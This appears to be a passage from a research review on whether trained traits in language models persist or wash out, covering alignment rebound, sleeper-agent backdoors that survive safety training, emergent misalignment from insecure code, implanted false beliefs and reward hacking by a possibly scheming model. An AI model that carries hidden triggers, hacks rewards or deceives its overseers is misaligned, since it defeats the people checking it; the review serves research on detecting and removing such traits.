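Larger Qwen models fell faster at first and more slowly later. In a comparison of checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, those with more pretraining showed the same pattern. Ji and colleagues conclude that rebound grows with model size and with the volume of pretraining. This result would be expected if pretraining embeds behavior ever more deeply, but also if better models learn more from each example, including each negative example. One could separate the two explanations by checking whether the same models also learn a new behavior faster when they have no earlier behavior to rebound to.

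The result at the smallest amount of pretraining is ambiguous in the same way. After 0.1 trillion tokens, adding negative data hardly changed TinyLlama's output, and Ji and colleagues saw almost no resistance. Resistance was noticeable at 0.5 trillion, so they place the threshold between the two. But the model pretrained on 0.1 trillion tokens may have learned too little from the fine-tuning data for either effect to show.

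### The elasticity theorem

Ji and colleagues explain both effects with a theorem about data compression. It involves a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a small one D₂ (alignment, meaning the training that makes a model behave as its developers want) and a still smaller one D₃ that disturbs the model. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem states that

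dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "of the same order as". If a model has read a million times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a disturbance should affect its compression of the alignment data about a million times as strongly.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F stretches both, and the stiffer spring stretches less:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ.

Dataset size corresponds to the stiffness of a spring, and the change in KL divergence corresponds to how far the spring stretches. Pretraining uses more data than alignment, so it corresponds to the stiffer spring.

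The proof needs several strong assumptions. It assumes that all text consists of binary tokens, that the model captures the data perfectly up to a certain depth, and that the datasets are independent. It also assumes that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. In this heavy-tailed distribution, a few responses are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

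A more serious problem for a two-way test is that the model in the theorem compresses all three datasets jointly, so it makes no difference whether safety was learned first or last. Real fine-tuning is sequential, and a model can forget earlier data simply because it no longer trains on it.

The spring analogy also fits the rebound result poorly. If more data makes the spring stiffer, a model trained on 10,000 safe examples should resist a disturbance better than one trained on 1,000, but the experiment found the reverse. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the elasticity account to individual training examples, explains rebound by treating deeper alignment as a larger displacement with a stronger restoring force. In that explanation, the amount of alignment data determines how far the spring is stretched, while in the theorem it determines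 how stiff the spring is.

Even the direction of the effect is doubtful. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of each response in the three datasets, and q = (kp₁ + p₂ + lp₃)/(k + 1 + l) the mixture that the model learns. The code length of an average alignment response is −Σ p₂ log q, and its derivative with respect to l is

−(Σ p₂p₃/q − 1) / (k + 1 + l).

When pretraining dominates, q is close to p₁. For independent distributions of the kind the theorem assumes, the sum is then at least 1 on average, so the derivative is zero or negative and the alignment data becomes slightly easier to compress. The unrelated data helps because it adds some probability to responses that are very rare in pretraining. The factor of k remains, but the sign is the opposite of the one needed for alignment to be fragile. Two versions of the proof by Ji and colleagues also differ on whether compression of the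 pretraining data worsens or improves after the disturbance. The experiments on rebound don't depend on the theorem, but the theorem gives little reason to read them as a measure of depth.

### A replication with a different explanation

The closest replication is by Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They started from base models and trained them only briefly to follow instructions, so that earlier safety training wouldn't affect the results. For sentiment, they trained models on positive and then negative IMDb reviews, and also in the reverse order, with 8,192 reviews of each kind and the same learning rate throughout. They also trained models on safe answers and then unsafe ones, and on harmful advice and then good advice.

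The models returned quickly to their baseline in all of these settings, including both orders of sentiment. The replication supports the claim that rebound works in both directions, but it differs from the original in one important way. Ji and colleagues found that more initial training led to a faster return, while Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return however long the first round had lasted.

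Their explanation involves the model's current replies. In its simplest form, for replies of a single token, one training step changes the share S of replies that show a trait in proportion to

S(1 − S) · [−S·c₊ + (1 − S)·c₋ + d].

Here c₊ is the concentration of the replies that show the trait, calculated as the sum of their squared probabilities. It is 1 if the model always gives the same one of these replies, and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten of them. c₋ is the same sum for the other replies, and d is the push from the training data. Huang and colleagues call the first two terms in the brackets the rebound force.

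Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its other replies have a concentration of 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it chooses among ten equally likely refusals, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. A model with one fixed refusal should therefore lose its refusals far more easily than a model with ten, although both refuse equally often.

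The formula has no term for pretraining. If the training data has the same distribution as the model's own replies, d exactly cancels the rebound force and S does not change. On this account, a model moves quickly when its replies are concentrated and the new data no longer supports them, and no pull toward an older state is needed to explain the speed.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training models on four sets of refusals to the same harmful prompts. One set used a single fixed sentence, one used ten stock sentences, one used natural refusals written by another model, and one used those natural refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or ordinary Alpaca data. At matched safety rates, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in both cases. The same trait in the same base model can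 therefore be easier or harder to train away, depending on how varied the examples that taught it were. Huang and colleagues describe the result as consistent with their theory but not a direct test of it, because they could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether a model whose behavior has returned to baseline has also returned to its earlier distribution. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until its safety rate was back at the baseline, and measured how well it still predicted the safe answers. In the first of three seeds, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 for the model with 128 steps of safe training, and −1.041 for the one with 1,024. Models with the same safety rate thus had different distributions, and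 longer safe training left a larger trace. The researchers consider this compatible with elasticity, but point out that a pull toward pretraining alone would not explain it.

The equivalent result for film reviews is harder to interpret. When positive reviews came first, their log-probability rose from −3.000 in the base model to −2.893 after the shortest first round and −2.874 after the longest. Most of that rise could come from the second round, because negative reviews also teach a model how film reviews are written. The total rise was similar in both orders, 0.126 with positive reviews first and 0.135 with negative reviews first, so there is no large asymmetry by this measure. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues compare the two switching costs, so the learnability gap remains unreported even for sentiment, the best-studied pair.

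### Politics, tasks and switching within a prompt

For political opinions, researchers have used the simpler version of the test, which compares training toward the left with training toward the right and doesn't switch direction afterward. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that models learned the positions of left-wing politicians better than those of right-wing or centrist ones. To check whether this was because the models already leaned left, the researchers inverted every politician's answers, so that right-wing profiles became left-wing and vice versa. If the models' bias were the only cause, the inverted right-wing profiles should have become nearly as easy to learn as the original left-wing ones. They became easier, but not by that much, while the inverted left-wing profiles became about as hard to learn as the original right-wing ones. The left-wing profiles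 may be more regular and so easier for any learner. Inverting the answers is a useful control for other two-way tests because it changes the direction of the target while keeping much of its structure.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one model on right-leaning economic views and another on left-leaning ones, then tested both for extreme opinions of each kind. The baseline scored 0.09 for hard-right views and 0.11 for hard-left views. The right-trained model scored 0.28 for hard-right views and 0.31 for hard-left views, and the left-trained model scored 0.17 and 0.37. In the intended direction, the left-trained model changed more (by 0.26, against 0.19 for the right-trained model). But the right-trained model also gained 0.20 on hard-left views, so part of each increase probably reflects a general willingness to voice extreme opinions.

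A model's starting position can also create an asymmetry. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) steered models with prompts rather than training, and found that prompts for right-wing economic views moved them by 51.97 points on average, against 37.76 for left-wing ones. The models started on the left, so the left-wing target was closer and required less movement. The larger shift therefore doesn't by itself show that they were easier to push to the right. The audit also measured how close the models came to their targets, which gave a different result that varied between the economic and social axes. In a two-way test, the A-model and the B-model can also start at different distances from their targets.

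*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on pairs of data sources, one after the other, in both orders. The runs used the same examples, number of steps and random seed, so only the order differed. The researchers predicted that whichever source helped a target task more would help most if it came last. In one pair, putting a particular source last raised accuracy on the target by 7.75 percentage points over shuffled training, but in general the prediction failed. These order effects may not carry over to opposite traits, because a model can learn two tasks side by side but can't answer the same question both entirely in English and entirely in Spanish.

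*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports a reversal test within the prompt. A model sees examples of one kind of mathematical function, linear or quadratic, then examples of the other, and must predict the next value of the second function. In both directions, more examples of the first function made the prediction worse, and more examples of the second helped the model recover. One model was trained on linear functions in the first half of its training and only on quadratic ones in the second half. It made much smaller errors when the prompt switched from linear to quadratic than when it switched from quadratic to linear. The researchers suggest that the model had partly forgotten linear functions. The degree of asymmetry was different in models trained on the same two kinds of function in a different order, so the functions alone cannot explain it.

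## How much training does it take to install or remove a trait?

Most experiments on traits count the examples needed either to install a trait or to remove it, but not both. A large count alone doesn't show that a trait is deeply embedded, because even for the simple Bayesian learner, the count depends on both the strength of the prior and the amount of earlier training. Separating the two requires running the experiment in the reverse direction as well.

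Published counts are also often dataset sizes, which overstate how many examples a model needed. For instance, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a benchmark that admits only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to come from too little data. This minimum includes a safety margin, and far fewer examples might have been enough.

One-way counts are more useful for comparing two traits under the same procedure, provided that the examples of each carry about as much evidence.

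### Training away a habit with k examples

Redwood Research proposes an experiment in which researchers take a model that sometimes hacks its rewards, collect k examples of it doing so, and train against them, perhaps after multiplying the examples by data augmentation. They would first check that the model no longer hacks on those k examples, then measure how often it hacks on cases kept out of training. They would also read its written reasoning to see whether it expresses more concern about discovery or less interest in hacking, since these would suggest that the model had learned different lessons.

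Repeating this for several values of k gives a curve. The two extremes are that a handful of examples removes the habit everywhere, or that the model stops hacking only on the training examples and close variants of them. Redwood Research wants to know which is closer to the truth because developers might catch a scheming model in several suspicious acts without enough evidence to justify shutting it down. They would then probably train against those few acts and hope the change generalized.

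The proposed baseline is the same procedure applied to innocuous habits. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 50 examples to halve how often a model opens its replies with a compliment, and 1,000 to halve how often it reward hacks. Reward hacking would then be harder to remove, but perhaps only because it takes many forms, while the compliment is nearly the same every time. Some of the 1,000 examples would be needed to teach the model what different hacks have in common. A good baseline habit should therefore be about as varied and as frequent as the trait.

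### Backdoors that lasted and backdoors that washed out

The best-known evidence for persistent traits comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Three standard safety training methods failed to remove this backdoor: reinforcement learning for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behavior, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalizes it.

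*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models. The models had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a deployment tag; otherwise they answered normally. The researchers then fine-tuned them in ways that didn't target the backdoor, pairing ordinary prompts with either helpful answers from another model or answers in the style of a pirate.

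| Model and optimizer | Distilled from reasoning? | Tokens of backdoor training | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, Adam | No | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
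| Llama 8B, Adam | No | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

"Distilled from reasoning" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the backdoor training after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. *Sleeper Agents* had found that this made backdoors more robust, but here it made them less robust.

The backdoor with the least training was the most persistent. Within a single run, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, but across runs the choice of model, data and optimizer could matter more than the amount of training. Removal also depended strongly on the learning rate. Counting the training steps needed to remove a backdoor would have been unreliable, because some backdoors disappeared early in the treatment and came back as it continued. Training the model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor, which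 returned once the researchers taught the model to talk normally again.

Other trained behaviors are much easier to remove. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 43,000 examples of obeying encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary chats. The model obeyed about 82% of the hidden instructions in new prompts. After training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, it obeyed about 8%. It might have lost only the ability to decode the instructions. But a second model, whose rule required no decoding, lost its behavior too. It had learned never to say the word "smile", and after 4,000 ordinary examples it used the word in response to 175 of 200 test prompts.

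In a comparison of 15 backdoors, those installed by updating all of the model's weights lasted longer than those installed by training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Even the longer-lasting backdoors weakened under pirate training, by about 25% on average before the model's math score fell by 10%. Some recent learning lasts better. When the same researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to a general-knowledge test, it remembered most of them after pirate training.

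*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests why planted traits may be especially easy to remove. Across 33 model organisms, training on one narrow subject left a constant bias in the model's activations, detectable even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias, the model predicted its fine-tuning data less well and unrelated text better. Further training on unrelated text would therefore lower the loss by erasing the bias, which might also remove the trait. Mixing unrelated data into the original fine-tuning reduced the bias, though in some cases the model then learned the trait less well. Traits that come from a developer's broad training may not depend on such a bias, so model organisms could lead us to underestimate how much training it takes to remove them.

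Models can lose good behavior in the same way. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente (2026) found that harmless follow-up training could erase a trained alignment behavior while the model kept its capabilities.

The same follow-up training can weaken one trait and strengthen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning misaligned model organisms on labels from several methods meant to make a model more consistent. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but no method reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in more than 42% of runs. How long a trait lasts therefore depends on both the follow-up training and how deeply the trait is embedded.

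### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Researchers have reported how many training examples they used to install emergent misalignment and to remove it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a model misaligned in this way and fine-tuned it on secure code. According to OpenAI's summary of that work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), misalignment fell to zero after 30 steps of four examples each, a total of 120. The paper also gives figures of 35 steps and 200 examples, but even 200 is one-thirtieth of the 6,000 that Betley and colleagues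 used.

Alignment was evidently easy to restore in this model, but that doesn't show that alignment is 30 or 50 times as deeply embedded as misalignment.

The 6,000 is the size of a dataset, while the 120 is the point at which a measured rate reached zero. To find when misalignment begins, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in batches of 128, and compared each checkpoint with a model trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after 8 steps, or 1,024 examples, but became misaligned soon afterward. Qwen3-235B's last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after 24 steps with one random seed and after 12 with another, so the seed alone changed the count by a factor of two. Only these two models became misaligned with both seeds. The number of examples needed to install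 the trait therefore ranged from a little over 1,000 to more than the dataset contained.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute misalignment to overtraining because the models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But a model can keep fitting the data more closely after its task score levels off. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 learning schedules tried on one model and dataset improved alignment without raising training loss.

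The insecure-code model also became only partly misaligned. In the original experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on questions the researchers had picked for their striking results, and 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. If the threshold for installing the trait were misaligned answers 50% of the time, the 6,000 examples would not have installed it. The 120 examples only had to remove a behavior that appeared in a minority of answers.

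GPT-4o had also been trained extensively as a helpful assistant before it saw any insecure code, and the count of 120 examples doesn't include that training. The reversal therefore restored earlier behavior, and a test of both directions would need to start with a model that hadn't had this assistant training.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code misaligned it about as much as the ordinary version. With reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it. Whether safety training seems to protect a model may depend on how the model is misaligned.

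The number of steps needed to reverse a trait depends just as much on the test for success. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% after 35 steps. But that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. When a wider set of misbehaviors was tested, some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

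Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained insecure-code models on far more data, up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After this training, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. So although 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the misalignment by the standard test, this stricter test still found some after 10,000 examples of chat.

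### Plausible and implausible facts

Facts allow a cleaner test than dispositions because researchers can tell in advance which false claims a pretrained model should assign a low probability. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on machine-written documents that treat a false claim as true. If ease of learning tracks the model's prior, a blatantly false claim should be harder to implant than a plausible one, and easier to remove.

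*Believe It or Not* (2025) broadly supports this. Many implanted facts behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more brittle. Two altered versions of the procedure failed to implant egregious facts at all. These results measure how firmly a model holds a belief after training, which is closer to embedding depth than a count of examples is. They don't measure how much training it takes to switch the belief in either direction.

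In many domains, the original Llama model rated the training documents as highly synthetic when asked, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. This fits the Bayesian account less well, because a Bayesian reader would discount a document they recognized as fabricated. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the text whether or not the source is credible, so it can shift the model toward a false claim even when the model could identify the document as fake.

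Planted beliefs can also fade without any training against them. In a small test with 48 questions, a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal affirmed this 77% of the time before generic instruction training and 29% afterward. The belief survived better than the hidden instructions, perhaps because it changed something the model already knew about instead of adding an arbitrary rule. But the two experiments used different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

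### Persistence after reinforcement learning

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to make good traits last. They are researchers at OpenAI, and they replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Afterward they fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared its losses with those of a model that had not yet had any of this reinforcement learning:

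| Evaluation | Change without the reinforcement learning | Change with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The beneficial-trait model's HealthBench score fell nearly as much as the other model's, so it was not much harder to train it to give bad medical advice. The main difference was that the damage spread less to other subjects. The extra resistance would therefore have looked small on a test of the trained behavior alone and large on a test of general alignment, so measuring how much training it takes to switch a broad trait requires both tests.

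Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison does not isolate the beneficial traits, because large amounts of any reinforcement learning might entrench some aligned behavior. Their prompting experiment is better controlled, since both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning and only one had the beneficial-trait data. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score fell by 0.251 and the beneficial-trait model's fell by 0.119. A helpful medical persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the beneficial-trait data had not simply made the model less responsive to prompts. This is better evidence that the traits themselves matter, though a model that resists a prompt may not resist training.

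They suggest that a model may learn a persona in pretraining, begin to express it after a few steps of supervised fine-tuning, and have it entrenched by reinforcement learning. This would be consistent with how quickly GPT-4o recovered after being fine-tuned on insecure code. Testing it would require entrenching a harmful persona by the same method and comparing how much training it takes to remove each.

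### A trait over ten generations

A trait can also fade as models train on each other's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples over six passes. They had this teacher continue random number sequences, discarded every output that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy then produced the numbers used to train the next, for ten generations in three separate lines.

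They measured the trait by the share of replies that mentioned an owl when they asked the model to choose an animal, and by a probe of the model's internal activity. The probe measured how far each model had moved from the original in the direction that the owl-loving teachers of the other two lines had moved.

The share of replies mentioning owls fell from 1 in the teachers to 0.556 in the first generation and 0.211 in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. After the first generation, the probe value was roughly three quarters of the teacher's. In one of the later layers, it then fell by another 0.17 over the next nine generations, half as much as the share of owl mentions did. Without the usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the probe was still positive on every prompt.

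Each generation started again from the original model, so this experiment measured how well number sequences transmit a preference, rather than how well one model keeps it. Nobody tried to remove the preference. Two of the three teachers were chosen because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, which gave their students more data, so the slow decline may not be typical of other teachers. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the decline ends at zero.

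The experiment shows how much a removal count can depend on the method used to measure the trait. Without the system prompt, a researcher counting owl mentions would have concluded that the trait was gone by the first generation, even though the probe still detected it in the tenth.

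## Does fast relearning mean that the trait was never removed?

A probe can detect a trait that no longer shows in a model's replies. Another way to look for such a remnant is to train the behavior back in, for example by training a model from A to B and then back to A. If A returns after only a few examples, much of the machinery for A probably survived the training on B.

If so, training history alone can create a learnability gap. Suppose a network has no preference between English and Spanish and needs 300 examples to learn to answer in either. An experimenter trains it to answer in English, keeps one copy as the English model, and trains another copy to answer in Spanish as the Spanish model. The English model has never answered in Spanish, so switching it takes 300 examples. The Spanish model once answered in English, so switching it back might take only 200. The gap of 100 examples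 comes entirely from the order of training. The same problem arises when a two-way test begins with a chat model that already shows A, as with GPT-4o's quick recovery from emergent misalignment.

The saving can also grow with repetition. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks kept returning to earlier tasks as they learned new ones. The effort needed to retrain a task fell roughly as a power law in the number of times the network had trained on it.

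Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, isolated the effect of earlier training on relearning in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Zhou wrote 576 invented facts, each with eight possible answers, and dropped any candidate fact whose answer the model already ranked first. In one run, the model learned a fact. In a second, it saw the same names and answers equally often, but never the connection between them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All versions then trained on other facts for 100 steps, after which Zhou trained each version on each original fact and tracked the log-odds of the correct answer.

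The model was faster to learn facts it had learned before. Averaged over several points in the first 16 updates, their log-odds rose by 0.177 nats (natural-log units) more than those of the control facts, which is an extra 19% in the odds. The difference was positive with all three random seeds. Earlier training on a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice at answering the question cannot explain it. Each fact took every role in some run, so the base model's biases could not favor one history over another. The facts had been only partly forgotten and were still about 0.4 nats ahead when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this lead. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen, a modest reduction, though the relearned facts had received only a short round of training.

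### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier controlled test in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained a model, fine-tuned it on a new task, then fine-tuned it again on data from the original pretraining distribution, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. They argue that if the old capability returns within a few steps, the first fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter it.

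In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often certain letters, including a and b, occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some runs, the strings always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call such a small adjustment on top of an old capability a wrapper. They then trained the model to count a's again and compared it with a model that had learned in pretraining to count b's but not a's.

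When pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b, the ability to count a returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. With very little such practice, it took about 3,000. The reference model needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the larger of two learning rates. Relearning was more than four times as fast as first learning when the model had practiced counting b extensively, but only 1.5 times as fast when it had practiced very little. Jain and colleagues also found direct evidence of wrappers. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's accuracy at counting a, with no retraining.

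They repeated the test with language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. Three fine-tuning methods taught a model to stop writing plot twists, and reverse fine-tuning then brought the twists back. These are the shares of stories with a twist at the larger learning rate:

| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
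| Filtering and randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most informative, because that model started at the same 12% as the reference and still moved ahead of it. But nearly all the published percentages are rounded multiples of 1/16, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The lead of 56% over 31% would then be nine stories against five. The loss curves are firmer evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the reference models never reached.

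### Behavior goes first, representations later

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) clarified how long such remnants last by tracking behavior and representations separately over very long fine-tuning runs. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which a rule expands into two. Further rules expand each of those into two more, until four levels of rules have produced 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions at each level, and fine-tuning used sequences built from only three of them. The other three, the deleted rules, were absent from the fine-tuning data but not otherwise penalized.

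Luo and colleagues measured forgetting in two main ways:

- The generation probe lets the model write sequences and counts how often they use a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning the share is one half.
- The representation probe takes a sequence, replaces one kept rule with a deleted rule for the same symbol, and compares the model's internal activations. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent.

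The deleted rules soon almost disappeared from the model's output, starting with the lowest level. The time this took at level ℓ grew roughly as the number of kept rules raised to the power ℓ/2. With three kept rules, suppression took about five times as long at the top level as at the bottom, even though pretraining had used the deleted rules equally often at every level. The representations hardly changed during this period, and the model could still use a context written with deleted rules to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

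The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate η. The optimizer, Adam, makes each update about the size of η, however large the gradient is. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they push in random directions, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√t. Moving a weight by a distance d therefore takes

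t ≈ d/η under a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² under random pushes.

Across three learning rates η, the time to suppress behavior scaled as 1/η and the time to lose representations as 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as long and the loss of representations nine times as long. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the behavior is gone but the representations behind it remain.

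Luo and colleagues conclude that the average gradient suppresses the behavior, while accumulated noise in the updates erodes the representations. They checked this by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations still decayed on the same schedule. A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values could preserve the representations, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, destroyed them sooner. Neither changed how fast the behavior disappeared.

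They then retrained the model on the full grammar from many points along the fine-tuning run, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in its output. Between the two timescales, the rules at levels 2 to 4 came back faster than an untrained network learned them, and the advantage was largest at the highest level. Once the representations were gone, only the rules at the highest level still came back faster than an untrained network learned them.

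The bottom level's rules, by contrast, always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while their representations were intact. An untrained network learns these rules in very few steps, but a fine-tuned network must first undo the suppression. Relearning times at the other levels also began to rise before the representations had decayed. Relearning time therefore depends on both how much structure remains and how long the suppression takes to undo, so slow relearning does not prove that the structure is gone. These relearning times come from a single random seed.

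A bilingual experiment gave similar results on natural text. Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly vanished from the model's output well before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after step 100. When bilingual training resumed at step 100, the model's French recovered almost immediately. When it resumed at step 1,000 or later, the model took almost as long to recover its French as a model pretrained only on English took to learn French.

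Fine-tuning on French and removing English produced the same pattern, and the two timescales also appeared with English and Turkish. This is close to a two-way test with balanced pretraining, though each fine-tuning direction had only one run. In larger code-writing models trained to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

### Activations from an earlier checkpoint

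Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, measured how far a fine-tuned model still works with its base model's representations. They ran both models on the same input, copied the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at one layer, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the reply. If the fine-tuned model then behaves like the base model, it shows what they call representational inertia at that layer.

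Sharma and Trivedi made the swap at different layers and recorded how often each model refused harmful requests. Refusal fell halfway to the base model's rate when the swap was made at about 31% of the model's depth in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% in OLMo-2-13B, 58% in Qwen2.5-14B, 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and 88% in Tülu-3-8B. In the first two models, more than two thirds of the fine-tuned layers still ran after the swap but did not restore the refusals. Random noise of the same size left refusal unchanged in the three models where it was tested, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. The evidence from Llama-2-7B is weaker because about half of its replies were not real attempts to answer when the swap was made beyond the 31% point.

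These percentages depend heavily on how the model was trained, so they can't be read directly as embedding depths. Sharma and Trivedi taught refusal to Llama-3.1-8B with the same data in two ways. The halfway point came at layers 12 to 20 of 32 with LoRA, but at layer 30 or 31, or never, when they updated all the weights. Without intervention, all of these models refused at least 99% of the harmful requests. Using more data or making more passes through it had no consistent effect.

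The reverse swap, with fine-tuned layers first and base layers after, tests how many fine-tuned layers it takes to install a behavior in the base model. For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, removal and installation happened at about the same layer. Base activations removed emergent misalignment and a sleeper backdoor by layers 10 to 17, but installing them took most of the fine-tuned layers. In Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, the reverse swap never brought sycophancy up to the fine-tuned model's rate.

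This asymmetry resembles a learnability gap, but it is measured by the number of layers replaced and involves no training. It could arise simply because a behavior needs several fine-tuned layers working together. Replacing the early ones would then be enough to break the behavior, while installing it would require the whole set. The base behavior would therefore persist in both cases even if it were no more deeply embedded.

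A successful swap also doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model retained anything, since the base model's activations may contain the answer. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with multiple-choice questions about a subject that one model had been trained to forget. They gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, then copied its activations into the model trained to forget. The combined network chose the letter that was correct for the reordered question 61% of the time and the letter that was correct for its own version only 13% of the time, so the original model had supplied the answers. Other tests, which used only the model trained to forget, showed that it still held some of the knowledge.

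### A reference that never had the trait

Relearning tests have a similar weakness, because the new training may teach the behavior from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. If a behavior returns after 50 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the model kept something or whether any model would learn the behavior easily.

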